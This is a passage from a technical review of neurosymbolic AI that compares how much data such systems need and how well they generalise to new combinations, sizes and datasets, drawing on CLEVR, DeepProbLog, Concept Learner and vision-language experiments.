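The system of Yi and colleagues needed few annotated programs. Its accuracy was 74.4 per cent with one program for each of the 90 question templates, 89.5 per cent with two for each, and 99.8 per cent with three.

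The main comparison was with IEP, an earlier system that also translates each question into a program. Both systems learned from annotated programs, but IEP runs the programs with learned neural modules, whereas the system by Yi and colleagues runs them with hand-written code and also had labelled scenes. The table shows both systems' accuracy on CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that people wrote about CLEVR images.

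| Annotated programs | IEP | Yi and colleagues | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7% | 60.2% | 21.5 |
| 200 | 40.1% | 65.2% | 25.1 |
| 500 | 49.2% | 67.8% | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.4% | 67.8% | 4.4 |
| 18,000 | 66.6% | 67.0% | 0.4 |

Here the system with written operations stopped improving by 500 annotated programs, and IEP did catch up, at 18,000. Neither reached 68 per cent, so something other than a shortage of programs limited both, perhaps questions that CLEVR's fixed set of operations cannot express.

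Systems with equal accuracy can also differ in what they learned. On the original CLEVR questions, Yi and colleagues' system recovered 88 per cent of the correct programs after 500 annotations. IEP recovered only half of them after 9,000 annotations, and it often reached the right answer through a long, wrong program.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* compares a system that uses no annotated programs with MAC and with TbD, a network of learned modules that trains on all 700,000 annotated programs. Because the Concept Learner starts from the output of an object detector, the comparison also includes versions of MAC and TbD that receive this output, either as masks marking where each object is or as a list of features for each object.

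| System | Accuracy with 10% of the data | Accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| MAC with object masks | 68.4% | 98.7% |
| MAC with object features | 51.2% | 79.5% |
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |
| TbD with object masks | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| TbD with object features | 52.6% | 84.1% |

The Concept Learner did as well with a tenth of the data as MAC did with all of it. The tenfold saving is a rough figure because the experiment used only two training-set sizes. MAC might have reached 98.9 per cent with half the data, and the Concept Learner might have reached it with a twentieth.

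The masks are the most useful part of this experiment because they gave the other systems something that usually only the neurosymbolic system has. They raised accuracy by about one point, leaving a 30-point gap unexplained. Object features made MAC and TbD worse, even when they were trained on all the data. The developers attribute this to how they built those versions, so a network designed around object features might have done better.

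The advantage was smaller when the systems had to learn one new concept. The developers trained each system on scenes with no purple objects and then gave it 100 images that contained some. The Concept Learner reached 93.9 per cent on questions about scenes with purple objects, compared with 89.3 per cent for IEP and 87.8 per cent for TbD. All three used a question parser already trained on all of CLEVR.

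### Robots that learn from demonstrations

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to simulated robot arms and a simulated forklift. A person demonstrates single skills, such as moving one block, names each skill, and indicates which before-and-after pictures show the same situation. This produces a graph of situations linked by skills. A solver, rather than a person, then finds the simplest planning rules that fit the graph, and an ordinary planner uses those rules to put the skills in order. Neural networks learn the movements from the demonstrations.

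Lorang and colleagues compared this system with three neural ones. One imitated whole demonstrations, and the other two used a learned high-level controller to direct learned low-level skills. The neurosymbolic system did better than the others at stacking three cubes, succeeding nearly every time after five demonstrations. All the systems performed about equally well at loading and unloading a pallet with the forklift, and the neurosymbolic one needed 30 demonstrations to master the steering. Planning rules didn't help with the pallet task because it involves one object and no planning.

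The gap was widest on the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that Duggan and colleagues also used. The neural systems never solved it, even after 500 demonstrations of the full task. The neurosymbolic system solved it reliably, although its performance was limited after only five demonstrations. Adding a few demonstrations of the reaching and placing movements improved its performance more than training from scratch on 30 demonstrations did.

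The five demonstrations each show one move, while the 500 each show a whole task, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Solving the three-piece puzzle takes at least seven moves, so 500 full solutions contain about 3,500 moves, and by that count the neurosymbolic system's advantage is even greater. However, the five demonstrations appear to include only the data for learning movements, because the solver also assumes a complete graph of the puzzle, which has 27 situations and 39 links, far more than five moves can trace. All the systems also received the objects' positions and orientations, with some noise, instead of camera images, so the experiment tests how much data planning and movement require, but not perception.

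### What else the systems with rules received

| System | Headline figure | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 300 to 30,000 labelled sums | The addition rule, and the fact that each image shows one of ten digits |
| Yi and colleagues | 270 annotated programs | 4,000 scenes with the outline, colour, material, shape, size and position of every object; hand-written operations |
| Concept Learner | A tenth of the training data | An object detector trained on 4,000 images with a box around every object; an image network pretrained on photographs; hand-written operations; a four-stage curriculum |
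| Lorang and colleagues | 5 demonstrations | Names for skills; matched pictures of situations |

DeepProbLog's comparison is the clearest of the four, because the extra help is only one line of code and a list of digits. In the system of Yi and colleagues, the 4,000 scenes supply labels for every concept the program can query. These labels take almost no work to produce in CLEVR, because the software that draws the scenes also records what is in them. For photographs, people would have to mark every object by hand.

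The Concept Learner learns colours, shapes and materials from questions and answers, and its developers' claim that it needs no annotations on images is true only of this part of the training. Its object detector was trained on 4,000 images with a box around each object, nearly as many as the 5,000 images from which the system learned its concepts. The system also learned from 20 generated questions per image, or 100,000 in all, which is a seventh of CLEVR's training questions. Accuracy fell by only half a point without pretraining on photographs, but the developers found the curriculum essential. It started with questions about single objects in simple scenes, then moved on to relations and then to complex questions.

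Two other CLEVR systems received less obvious help. *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports training on 1,000 pairs of questions and programs, or 0.143 per cent of those available. But the system also trained on all the programs in the training set, without their questions, to learn what a typical program looks like. The system in *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning via Integrating Neural Perception, Grammar Parsing, and Symbolic Reasoning* (2020) had no annotated programs, but it had a dictionary that linked keywords to operations, such as "how many" to counting and "red" to selecting red objects. Someone who writes such a dictionary has already done much of the translation from question to program.

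The hand-written operations also suit CLEVR unusually well. They match the ones that generated its questions, so every question has a program that answers it exactly. Real questions about photographs may have no such program. On questions of this kind, the Concept Learner's accuracy was comparable to that of MAC and of a simple end-to-end network.

The semantic loss can learn from unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, so a count of labels can understate how much data it used. Another method that learns from the same unlabelled images is therefore a better comparison than a network trained on the labelled images alone.

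### Could an end-to-end model use the same information?

Someone who has written the rules can often use them to generate training examples. With CLEVR's question templates, its operations and a set of labelled scenes, they can produce any number of questions with correct answers. CLEVR's designers made the 700,000 training questions in much the same way. An end-to-end model trained on all of CLEVR has therefore already received the rules in the form of examples. MAC, one such model, learned them well enough to reach 98.9 per cent accuracy.

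In CLEVR, the rules gave a tenfold saving in examples that a computer can generate with almost no effort. The same saving would matter far more for photographs or medical scans, where a person has to supply every answer, but rules for those images are also harder to write and less likely to fit.

A fairer test would give MAC a tenth of the images and as many generated questions about them as it could use. None of the CLEVR comparisons above includes this test, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gap would remain. The extra questions would teach MAC more about counting and comparing, but it would see no additional images.

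Digit addition leaves less room for this. If the digits have no labels, the rule alone can create only a few new examples. Swapping the two images leaves the sum unchanged, which doubles the training set. With two-digit numbers, swapping the tens digits, the units digits or both gives four versions of each example. In the counting argument, knowing that order does not matter lowered the bound far less than the full rule did, so swapping would probably recover only part of the advantage. With labelled digits, the rule could generate far more examples, since a hundred images make 10,000 ordered pairs with known sums. But anyone who has labelled digits can train a digit reader on them and add up its outputs, which is again a neurosymbolic system.

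For the Towers of Hanoi, the graph contains every solution. Lorang and colleagues could have used it to generate the shortest route between each of the 702 possible pairs of start and goal, and trained the high-level controllers of the neural systems on those routes. The neural systems had only demonstrations to learn from, and their failure after 500 demonstrations shows that they could not work out the puzzle's structure that way. They might still have learned it from a list of solutions.

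### Slow and failed training

Systems that need few examples may need a lot of computation for each one. In 2026, Sinha and colleagues measured the time and memory used by DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS on four small tasks. On digit addition, DeepProbLog and Scallop each took about 6 milliseconds per training example, and DomiKnowS took 38. The study did not record accuracy or include an end-to-end model for comparison, so it doesn't show how many examples the systems need.

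The differences were larger on a task with 1,000 training images, where the question was always whether a red shape was above a blue circle. DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per example and Scallop took 13. One pass through the training set would take DeepProbLog more than twelve minutes and Scallop about 13 seconds. *DeepStochLog* (2021), which introduces a related language, reports that DeepProbLog matched the new language on expressions of length 1 and 3 but was infeasible to train on expressions of length 5 or more.

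Training can also fail outright when only the answers have labels. In one experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, each example consisted of three images, the third showing the sum of the first two. The network soon learned to read every image as a 0. Since 0 + 0 = 0, this satisfied the rule on every example, and more examples of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers then added a penalty for giving the same reading too often. With a low weight on the penalty, the network still read every image as a 0. With a medium weight it sometimes learned the digits, and with a high weight it always did.

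In another experiment, the system had to learn to recognise playing cards from the chances of winning, losing or drawing a simplified poker game. Four of the ten runs failed, for example by confusing queens with aces, even though a tenth of the examples named one of the cards. In the other six, the system recognised every card. The published averages cover only those six runs, so they show how well the method performs only when training succeeds. Anyone planning to use such a system has to allow for failed runs and needs some labelled concepts to identify them.

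A few concept labels can make a large difference. The same paper describes a task in which each image shows two coins and the label records only whether they show the same side. One network reads each coin. The researchers varied the number of extra examples in which one coin was also labelled heads or tails, and ran the experiment 100 times for each number.

| Extra labelled examples | Intended reading | Another reading that fits the rule | No solution |
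|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 100 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without coin labels, networks trained with the rule and the answers learned the intended reading in only about one run in nine. In a third of the runs, they learned a different reading that fitted the rule equally well, such as one with heads and tails swapped. Ten labels eliminated nearly all of these alternative readings and most of the outright failures. Adding more than 20 labels made no further difference, and about one run in 25 still failed.

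## Why should written rules carry over to data unlike the training data?

The guarantees of learning theory assume that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. According to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), the theory has little to offer on out-of-distribution data and gives no guarantees in the general case. The argument for written rules on such data therefore does not depend on the number of training examples, and it applies only to systems that still use their rules at test time.

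### Five premises

The argument makes five assumptions about the new setting:

1. The written rules still hold.
2. The concept extractor still tells the concepts apart accurately.
3. Its concepts mean what the rules take them to mean.
4. The concepts cover everything in the input that matters to the answer.
5. The system can still compute the answer in a reasonable time.

If all five are true, the answer is correct however unusual the case. A program gives 9 for 4 + 5 whether that pair made up a tenth of the training data or none of it, because the calculation doesn't use the pair's frequency.

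An extractor must both tell concepts apart and name them correctly. One that calls every 4 a 5 and every 5 a 4 meets only the first requirement. The more concepts an extractor must identify in each example, the more accurately it must identify each one. If it reads 99 per cent of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it reads both digits in a pair correctly 98 per cent of the time, but every digit in two 50-digit numbers only 37 per cent of the time.

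| Shift | Example in digit addition | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | A pair of digits that never appeared together in training | The meaning of the concepts, if the training pairs allowed more than one reading |
| Size | Two 50-digit numbers | Accurate reading of every digit; computation in a reasonable time; the rules, if they cover only single digits |
| Perceptual | Photographs of house numbers | Accurate reading |
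| Rule | The difference instead of the sum | The rules; if someone replaces them, the meaning and coverage of the concepts |

Combination shift can cause errors even when the extractor has seen every digit before. Suppose that 4s and 5s appeared in training only paired with each other. An extractor that swapped the two would still get every training sum right, because 5 + 4 is also 9. Given a 4 and a 7, the system would answer 12 instead of 11.

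Replacing a rule can expose the same kind of error. An extractor trained on the last digit of each sum may have learned to read every digit as five more than it is. If someone then switches the system to ordinary addition, it reads 2 and 3 as 7 and 8 and answers 15 instead of 5.

The vocabulary of concepts also limits where written rules can carry over. An extractor with ten outputs, one for each digit, can only classify a minus sign as a digit. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent has a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, which also predicts symbolic properties of each situation. A person can give the agent a new task by writing a new reward in terms of those properties. This fails if the task depends on a property outside the vocabulary, even when the network's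 internal state contains the relevant information. It also fails if the predicted properties don't match the real ones, because the agent is then rewarded for the wrong things.

Studies of new combinations do not all test the same premise. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) defines the shift in terms of atoms $\mathcal{A}$, the basic parts, and compounds $\mathcal{C}$, the ways of combining them. The atoms have the same distribution in training and testing, but no compound appears in both:

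$$P(\mathcal{A} \mid \text{train}) = P(\mathcal{A} \mid \text{test}), \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$$

The paper then applies the term to three tests: unseen symbols under familiar rules, new basic rules, and new chains of familiar rules. Only the chains clearly fit the definition. Unseen symbols instead test the vocabulary, and new basic rules test whether the written rules still hold.

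Even with correct rules and concepts, the computation may be too slow. Marra and colleagues note that exactly adding up the probabilities of all the readings that fit a set of rules is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method is fast in every case. A pair of 50-digit numbers has $10^{100}$ possible readings. For addition, a program can avoid going through them all by working column by column and passing on only a carry, but many rules have no such shortcut. Ilievski and colleagues point out that for some richer logics the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every question.

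Approximation can reduce computation. Marra and colleagues describe algorithms that compute upper and lower bounds on an answer's probability and tighten them as they run. The system can stop once one answer's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, because more computation would not change its choice.

### Why a network need not extend what it learned

An end-to-end model has no written rule to apply to an unfamiliar case, so it relies on what it learned from examples. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn saw this as a problem for the neural networks of their time as models of the mind. They argued that human thought has systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who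 had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each phrase is a separate item. They concluded that the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, and that a network without such parts does not explain systematicity.

An end-to-end model for digit addition could memorise each sum separately, and so learn 4 + 5 without learning 5 + 4. An addition program applies the same operation to the same two digits in both cases.

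Fodor and Pylyshyn also discussed problems of unlimited size. Pencil and paper let a person add longer numbers without learning anything new about addition. A conventional computer can get more memory without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. An end-to-end model whose 19 outputs stand for the sums from 0 to 18 cannot give 63 as the answer to 38 + 25.

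The argument from systematicity is about what a design guarantees, so it leaves open what a network might learn from suitable data. It also doesn't extend to vocabulary, since, as Fodor and Pylyshyn observe, someone can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Similarly, a concept extractor that reads 4s correctly may still misread 5s. Systematicity is therefore a reason to trust the step from concepts to answer, but not the step from image to concepts.

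Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, behave outside their training range. They showed that a network's output soon becomes linear along any straight line away from the origin. Their proof covers only two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, but they saw the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

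*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x^2$. A ReLU network that fits it well between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at $x = 3$, so beyond that point it follows roughly $6x - 9$. At $x = 6$ this gives 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 100$ it gives 591 instead of 10,000.

The same theory predicts where networks succeed. Xu and colleagues proved that a network can learn a linear function and extend it correctly if its training examples lie in every direction from the origin. Addition is a linear function, unlike multiplication. A plain network that receives numbers instead of images could therefore learn to add numbers far larger than any in its training data, if that data included both positive and negative numbers. Training examples fail to meet the condition when some combinations of features are missing, as when every camel in a set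 of photographs stands in a desert.

Building part of the solution into a network can leave it with only a linear function to learn. In the shortest-path task, a graph neural network built to keep the smallest total only has to learn to add distances. Xu and colleagues found that such networks could handle graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths not seen in training. Networks that summed over neighbouring nodes had to learn to take the minimum, and they extrapolated poorly.

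The built-in step made less difference on data like the training data, where a network can approximate the minimum well enough. Knowledge that adds little accuracy in an ordinary test may therefore matter a great deal on OOD data. Another experiment on predicting how objects move under gravity showed a similar effect. The researchers combined the masses and positions into a new input proportional to the pull between each pair of objects. The new input added no information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

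Xu and colleagues describe neurosymbolic programs, including the CLEVR systems of Yi and colleagues and the Concept Learner, as a further step in the same direction. However, their explanation applies only if the learned part is nearly linear, and recognising a digit from its pixels is not a nearly linear task. Image networks may also fail differently. Rocha and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, tend towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the single prediction that would best fit all the training data. For a digit reader trained on equally common digits, it would be a probability of about 0.1 for each digit.

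### Does generalisation require exactness?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses to answer is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The parts and operations of the two must correspond for every possible input, a property they call exactness at inference. A program that computes $x^2$ has this property, but a network fitted to points on the curve does not, however small its error on those points.

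The criterion allows a system to find its rule by approximate methods, as long as it then runs the rule itself. Rocha and colleagues cite a system that used gradient descent to search for a logic program and then discarded the network. The system learned from the integers 0 to 6, and the resulting program worked on integers of any size. An exact answer can also be a probability, if the system computes it correctly from the right quantities.

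Rocha and colleagues add that when a system has both learned and written parts, a result is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it. DeepProbLog's logic is exact relative to the probabilities it receives, but its answers are still subject to the limits of the digit reader. Logic Tensor Networks fail the criterion because they judge new cases with fitted networks and combine the results with fuzzy logic. A developer can check for such dependencies by inspecting the design before running any experiment.

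One of their experiments uses the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$. The training data were 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points were at distances of up to 4. A search over formulas recovered the exact expression. A group of six neural networks had an average error above 4, although the true values always lie between −1 and 1. But the search had the sine function among its building blocks, and it returned a wrong formula when the researchers removed sine. The experiment shows that an exact rule extrapolates well once a system has it, but finding the rule depended on having the right building blocks.

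Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem. It is plausible, and nearly true by definition, as a condition for guaranteed exact answers. But it is too strong as a condition for generalising at all, and their own paper contains a counterexample. GraIL is a network that predicts missing facts in a database from the pattern of known facts around them. It scores each candidate with a fitted function, yet it works on entities, and even whole databases, that were absent from training. Rocha and colleagues accept that this is generalisation, but call it graded rather than exact.

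No digit classifier meets the criterion, because nobody has an exact definition of a handwritten 4. An approximation can still be enough, because the classifier only has to make 4 the most probable digit. If unfamiliar handwriting lowers the probability of 4 from 0.99 to 0.7, the classifier still reads it as 4. Rocha and colleagues warn that small errors can grow when one fitted step feeds another, but a system that chooses a single digit before adding removes such errors at that point.

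The criterion also rejects a digit reader whether it gets 99 per cent of photographed digits right or only half. This difference in accuracy determines whether the system is useful, and only an experiment can measure it.

### Obeying the rules and being correct

A system can obey its rules on every input and still give wrong answers. Suppose a system reads a handwritten Sudoku puzzle and solves it. If it misreads a clue and the altered puzzle still has a solution, it can produce a valid grid for the wrong puzzle. The grid would pass a test that checks only the rules of Sudoku. Experiments on out-of-distribution data therefore need to measure accuracy as well as compliance with the rules.

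Safety guarantees have the same limitation. Marra and colleagues discuss shields, components that block actions forbidden by a formal specification. A shield that stops a car at red lights works only if the car recognises the light. More generally, a guarantee covers what the user wants only if the specification expresses it correctly and the symbols keep their intended meaning. Marconato and colleagues warn that a system with badly learned concepts may behave erratically on OOD data even though its predictions comply with the rules.

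The rules can sometimes reveal a misreading. If the Sudoku system reads two 7s in the same row, no valid grid exists, so it can reject that reading and try the next most probable one. Digit addition has no such check at test time, because any two digits have a sum. Rules can therefore protect against perceptual shift only to the extent that they rule out the misreadings that occur.

### How often researchers had tested the expectation

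Two reviews counted how many papers addressed or reported each expected benefit. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covered 43 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) covered 59 studies of systems that process text.

| Benefit | Saker and colleagues (43 papers) | Hamilton and colleagues (59 studies) |
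|---|---|---|
| Handling OOD data | 8 | 15 |
| Learning from less data | 7 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 20 |
| Reasoning | Not counted | 34 |
| Transfer to new domains | Not counted | 12 |
| Recovery from errors | 2 | Not counted |

About a fifth of the papers in the first review and a quarter of the studies in the second addressed or reported OOD generalisation. Nine of the 59 text studies reported both OOD generalisation and learning from less data, and 12 reported none of the five benefits. Hamilton and colleagues judged that the field was "not there yet", but they also said they had too few results for firm conclusions.

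The counts reflect what researchers claimed about their systems more than how well the systems worked. Saker and colleagues chose papers mostly by reading abstracts and usually accepted the researchers' own description of the benefits. Hamilton and colleagues read the studies in full but also recorded benefits as the researchers reported them. A benefit may be missing only because nobody tested for it. Almost every text study used its own dataset, so the reviewers could not compare performance. Over 80 per cent of these studies did not provide code or details of the computing setup.

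Classification was difficult too. In the first round of screening for the text review, two researchers agreed on which studies to include with a kappa score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They later resolved their disagreements by reading and discussing the papers. The two reviews also differ on the Concept Learner, which appears in both. Hamilton and colleagues credit it with learning from less data because of its results with a tenth of the training images, but Saker and colleagues do not list it under that benefit.

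In 2026, Marra and colleagues still described OOD generalisation as a hypothesis, though they cited some encouraging results. Neural Logic Machines, networks designed to imitate logical rules, learned sorting and graph problems from small examples and then solved larger ones. Another system did better than purely neural ones at adding longer numbers and choosing moves in Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more discs. These results all concern size shift, whereas the hypothesis is about familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations.

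## Do these systems handle new combinations of familiar parts?

These systems often handle new combinations of familiar parts, provided that their neural networks can too. The hand-written program works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar combinations, but a network first has to extract the symbols from the image. In question answering, a second network, the question parser, also has to translate the question into a program. In most of the experiments on new combinations, the failures of neurosymbolic systems came from one of these two networks.

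### A comparison on photographs

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) reports the broadest controlled comparison of its time. Its neurosymbolic system had the same stages as the CLEVR system of Yi and colleagues. A language model (T5 in the results below) translated the question into a program. A second network turned each photograph into a scene graph listing the objects, their attributes and their relations. An executor ran the program on the graph. The end-to-end models were VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VinVL, all pretrained on images with text and then fine-tuned on the questions.

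The questions came from three datasets. GQA has computer-generated questions about single photographs, COVR has computer-generated questions about up to five photographs, and VQA has questions written by people. Zhu and colleagues also ran the programs on correct scene graphs, which separates errors in reading the image from errors in parsing the question.

Their segment-combine test changed the set of photographs. For a COVR question such as "How many images have 2 bottles?", the researchers placed each original photograph among random unrelated ones, asked the question about each new set, and added up the answers. The total should equal the answer for the original set. For yes/no questions, the combined answer was "yes" if any separate answer was "yes".

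Bitton and colleagues built the GQA contrast set by changing the question instead, replacing one object in it with another and updating the correct answer.

| Change | End-to-end model | Its accuracy before and after | Neurosymbolic accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs, counting | VisualBERT | 55.8% → 44.6% | 49.0% → 49.0% |
| Unrelated photographs, yes/no | VisualBERT | 72.1% → 52.5% | 70.9% → 70.8% |
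| Different object in the question | VinVL | 89.1% → 73.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |

When unrelated photographs were included, VisualBERT answered "no" to 93 per cent of the yes/no questions. COVR mixes relevant photographs with distracting ones, and Zhu and colleagues think the network had learned to answer "no" when many of the photographs looked irrelevant. The neurosymbolic system's stability on this test follows almost directly from its design, because it processes each photograph separately and unrelated ones cannot affect how it processes the relevant one.

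On the contrast set, VinVL's score fell by almost 16 points and the neurosymbolic system's fell by 0.2. But VinVL had started nearly 15 points ahead, so the neurosymbolic system scored less than a point higher. It would have reached 85 per cent with correct scene graphs, so misread photographs lowered its score by about 11 points.

### Unfamiliar words for familiar ideas

Zhu and colleagues built another contrast set from COVR by changing phrases such as "at least", "no" and "all". This time the neurosymbolic system lost accuracy as well. The table shows accuracy on the new wording with no training examples of it and with five.

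| New wording | VisualBERT, 0 → 5 examples | Neurosymbolic, 0 → 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| "At least" becomes "no less than" (counting) | 54.0% → 56.3% | 21.5% → 39.2% |
| "At least" becomes "no less than" (yes/no) | 68.3% → 78.7% | 48.4% → 69.8% |
| "At least" becomes "less than" (yes/no) | 21.1% → 45.5% | 52.9% → 70.7% |
| "No" becomes "at least one" (yes/no) | 83.9% → 84.6% | 53.9% → 71.3% |
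| "All" becomes "either none or only some" (yes/no) | 36.2% → 56.0% | 57.5% → 73.9% |

Some of these changes had little effect on the end-to-end models' answers. When "less than" replaced "at least", the models gave the same answer in 96 per cent of cases, although the correct answer had reversed. The neurosymbolic system had trouble even when the meaning stayed the same, because its parser often mistranslated the unfamiliar phrase. The system scored 52.9 per cent on "less than", which is higher than VisualBERT's 21.1 but about what guessing would achieve on yes/no questions.

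Five examples raised the neurosymbolic system's accuracy by 16 to 21 points in every row. VisualBERT made comparable gains only where it had been doing worse than guessing. With correct scene graphs, the neurosymbolic system would have passed 90 per cent on all four yes/no rows after five examples. Its parser therefore interpreted nearly all the new phrases correctly, but errors in reading the photographs kept much of the improvement from showing in the system's measured accuracy.

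### New types of question

In a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues removed every question of one type from training but kept questions of other types that contained its parts. Training might include "What is the child sitting on?" and "Is the child sitting on a swing?" but no question like "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?" They ran the test with two versions of the language in which the parser writes its programs.

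| Type of question missing from training | VisualBERT | Neurosymbolic, original language | Neurosymbolic, redesigned language | Redesigned language, correct scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two objects | 1.6% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 50.9% |
| Whether all the objects share an attribute | 71.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 48.4% |
| Whether an object has an attribute | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 34.4% |

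The scores were zero for the original language because the parser could not produce an operation it had never seen. COVR's language had a separate operation for each kind of choice, such as `choose_name` for objects and `choose_attr` for attributes, and only the missing type of question used `choose_name`. The redesigned language has a single `choose` operation and specifies the kind of choice as an argument. The parser had seen `choose` with attributes and `name` with other operations, so it could combine the two. The redesign also roughly halved the number of operations, from 33.

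Even the improved scores are low. A network that was given only the questions, not the photographs, got 52.0 per cent of the either-or questions right, though it had trained on questions of that type. The parser's score of 46.2 per cent shows that it could sometimes build the new program but was far from reliable. VisualBERT scored near zero, much worse than guessing between the two options, so it probably gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "yes" to an either-or question.

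VisualBERT did well on one type, which includes questions such as "Do all cats that are on a floor have the same color?" Zhu and colleagues found that the wording resembles that of a type in the training data, which asks whether two particular animals or objects have the same colour. This similarity helped the end-to-end model, but the parser would have needed similar programs, and the programs for the two types are quite different.

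The neurosymbolic system did best when the researchers held out a pairing of properties, such as counting together with an attribute, instead of a whole type of question. In three such tests, its accuracy was at most 1.5 points below its ordinary level, while VisualBERT's was 4 to 8 points below. With correct scene graphs, the neurosymbolic system would have scored at least 99 per cent on all three.

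### Choosing a language that the parser can write

Many newer systems have a general language model write the programs without training it on the dataset, but the design of the program language still affects how often the programs run. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for their system, *NePTune*, and several others, and measured how many ran without an error. On CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes, 97 per cent of the Python programs for NePTune ran, compared with 64 and 70 per cent for two systems with their own logical notation. On descriptions of objects in photographs, the figures were 99 per cent for NePTune and 23 per cent for a system that uses ProbLog.

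Kamali and Kordjamshidi chose Python partly because language models are trained on so much of it. But ViperGPT, another system that uses Python, scored only 49 per cent on the photographs. Its errors often came from programs that picked an object by a fixed position in a list. A program can also run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing.

The language also limits which questions the system can answer. The earlier CLEVR systems levelled off below 68 per cent on CLEVR-Humans, however many annotated programs they had. A version of NePTune restricted to logical formulas reached 68.5 per cent, and adding Python features such as loops and conditions raised this to 87.7. This supports the suspicion that the fixed set of operations limited the earlier systems. But the pretrained network that NePTune uses to read images scored 86.0 per cent on the same questions without any programs.

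### From one dataset to another

Zhu and colleagues' neurosymbolic system failed badly when they trained it on GQA and tested it on VQA. It answered 8.3 per cent of the open questions correctly, compared with 78.7 per cent for LXMERT. On yes/no questions it scored 52.0 per cent, while LXMERT scored 86.4 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues checked 40 VQA questions by hand and found that the parser had translated more than three quarters of them correctly, while fewer than a tenth needed an operation that the language lacked. But 80 per cent of the programs for open questions searched for an object that was missing from the scene graph, compared with only 5 per cent within GQA. A program might search for a "mattress" when the scene graph called the same object a "bed". The researchers had compiled a dictionary of matching names from GQA's training data, but it covered too few of the names in VQA.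 Other objects were missing because the network failed to detect them in the new photographs. The test therefore measured vocabulary and image recognition more than the handling of new combinations.

Later systems have tried to make the vocabulary less rigid. In *NeSyCoCo*, Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024) represented each concept by a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. They tested this on CLEVR by replacing concept names in the programs with synonyms absent from training. Accuracy was 92.1 per cent with one name changed and 73.4 per cent with every listed name changed, compared with 49.5 per cent for LEFT, an earlier neurosymbolic system that learned each name separately. The method depends on the quality of the vectors. The system applied "huge" to nearly the same objects as "large", but its scores for "ball" were unrelated to its scores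 for "sphere".

Another approach uses pretrained vision networks that accept object names in ordinary language. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, trained such a system on GQA and tested it on questions about photographs from another collection, Open Images. Their comparison is better controlled than the one between GQA and VQA, because the same network, InternVL1.5, answered the whole question in one condition and smaller questions from a program in the other.

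| How InternVL1.5 trained and answered | GQA | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole questions | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| Trained on whole questions, tested inside programs | Not given | 43.5% |
| Trained and tested inside programs | 58.0% | 44.7% |

The collapse has disappeared, but using programs raised the score by only two points on the new dataset and lowered it by almost seven on the original one. Wan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way programs divide up the task. Whole questions and photographs differ a lot between the two datasets, but once a program has cropped the photograph to one person and reduced the question to what that person is wearing, the remaining task looks much the same in both. The researchers examined samples of the errors by hand and traced most to the vision networks and very few to the programs.

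### A parser that stumbled over "and" and "or"

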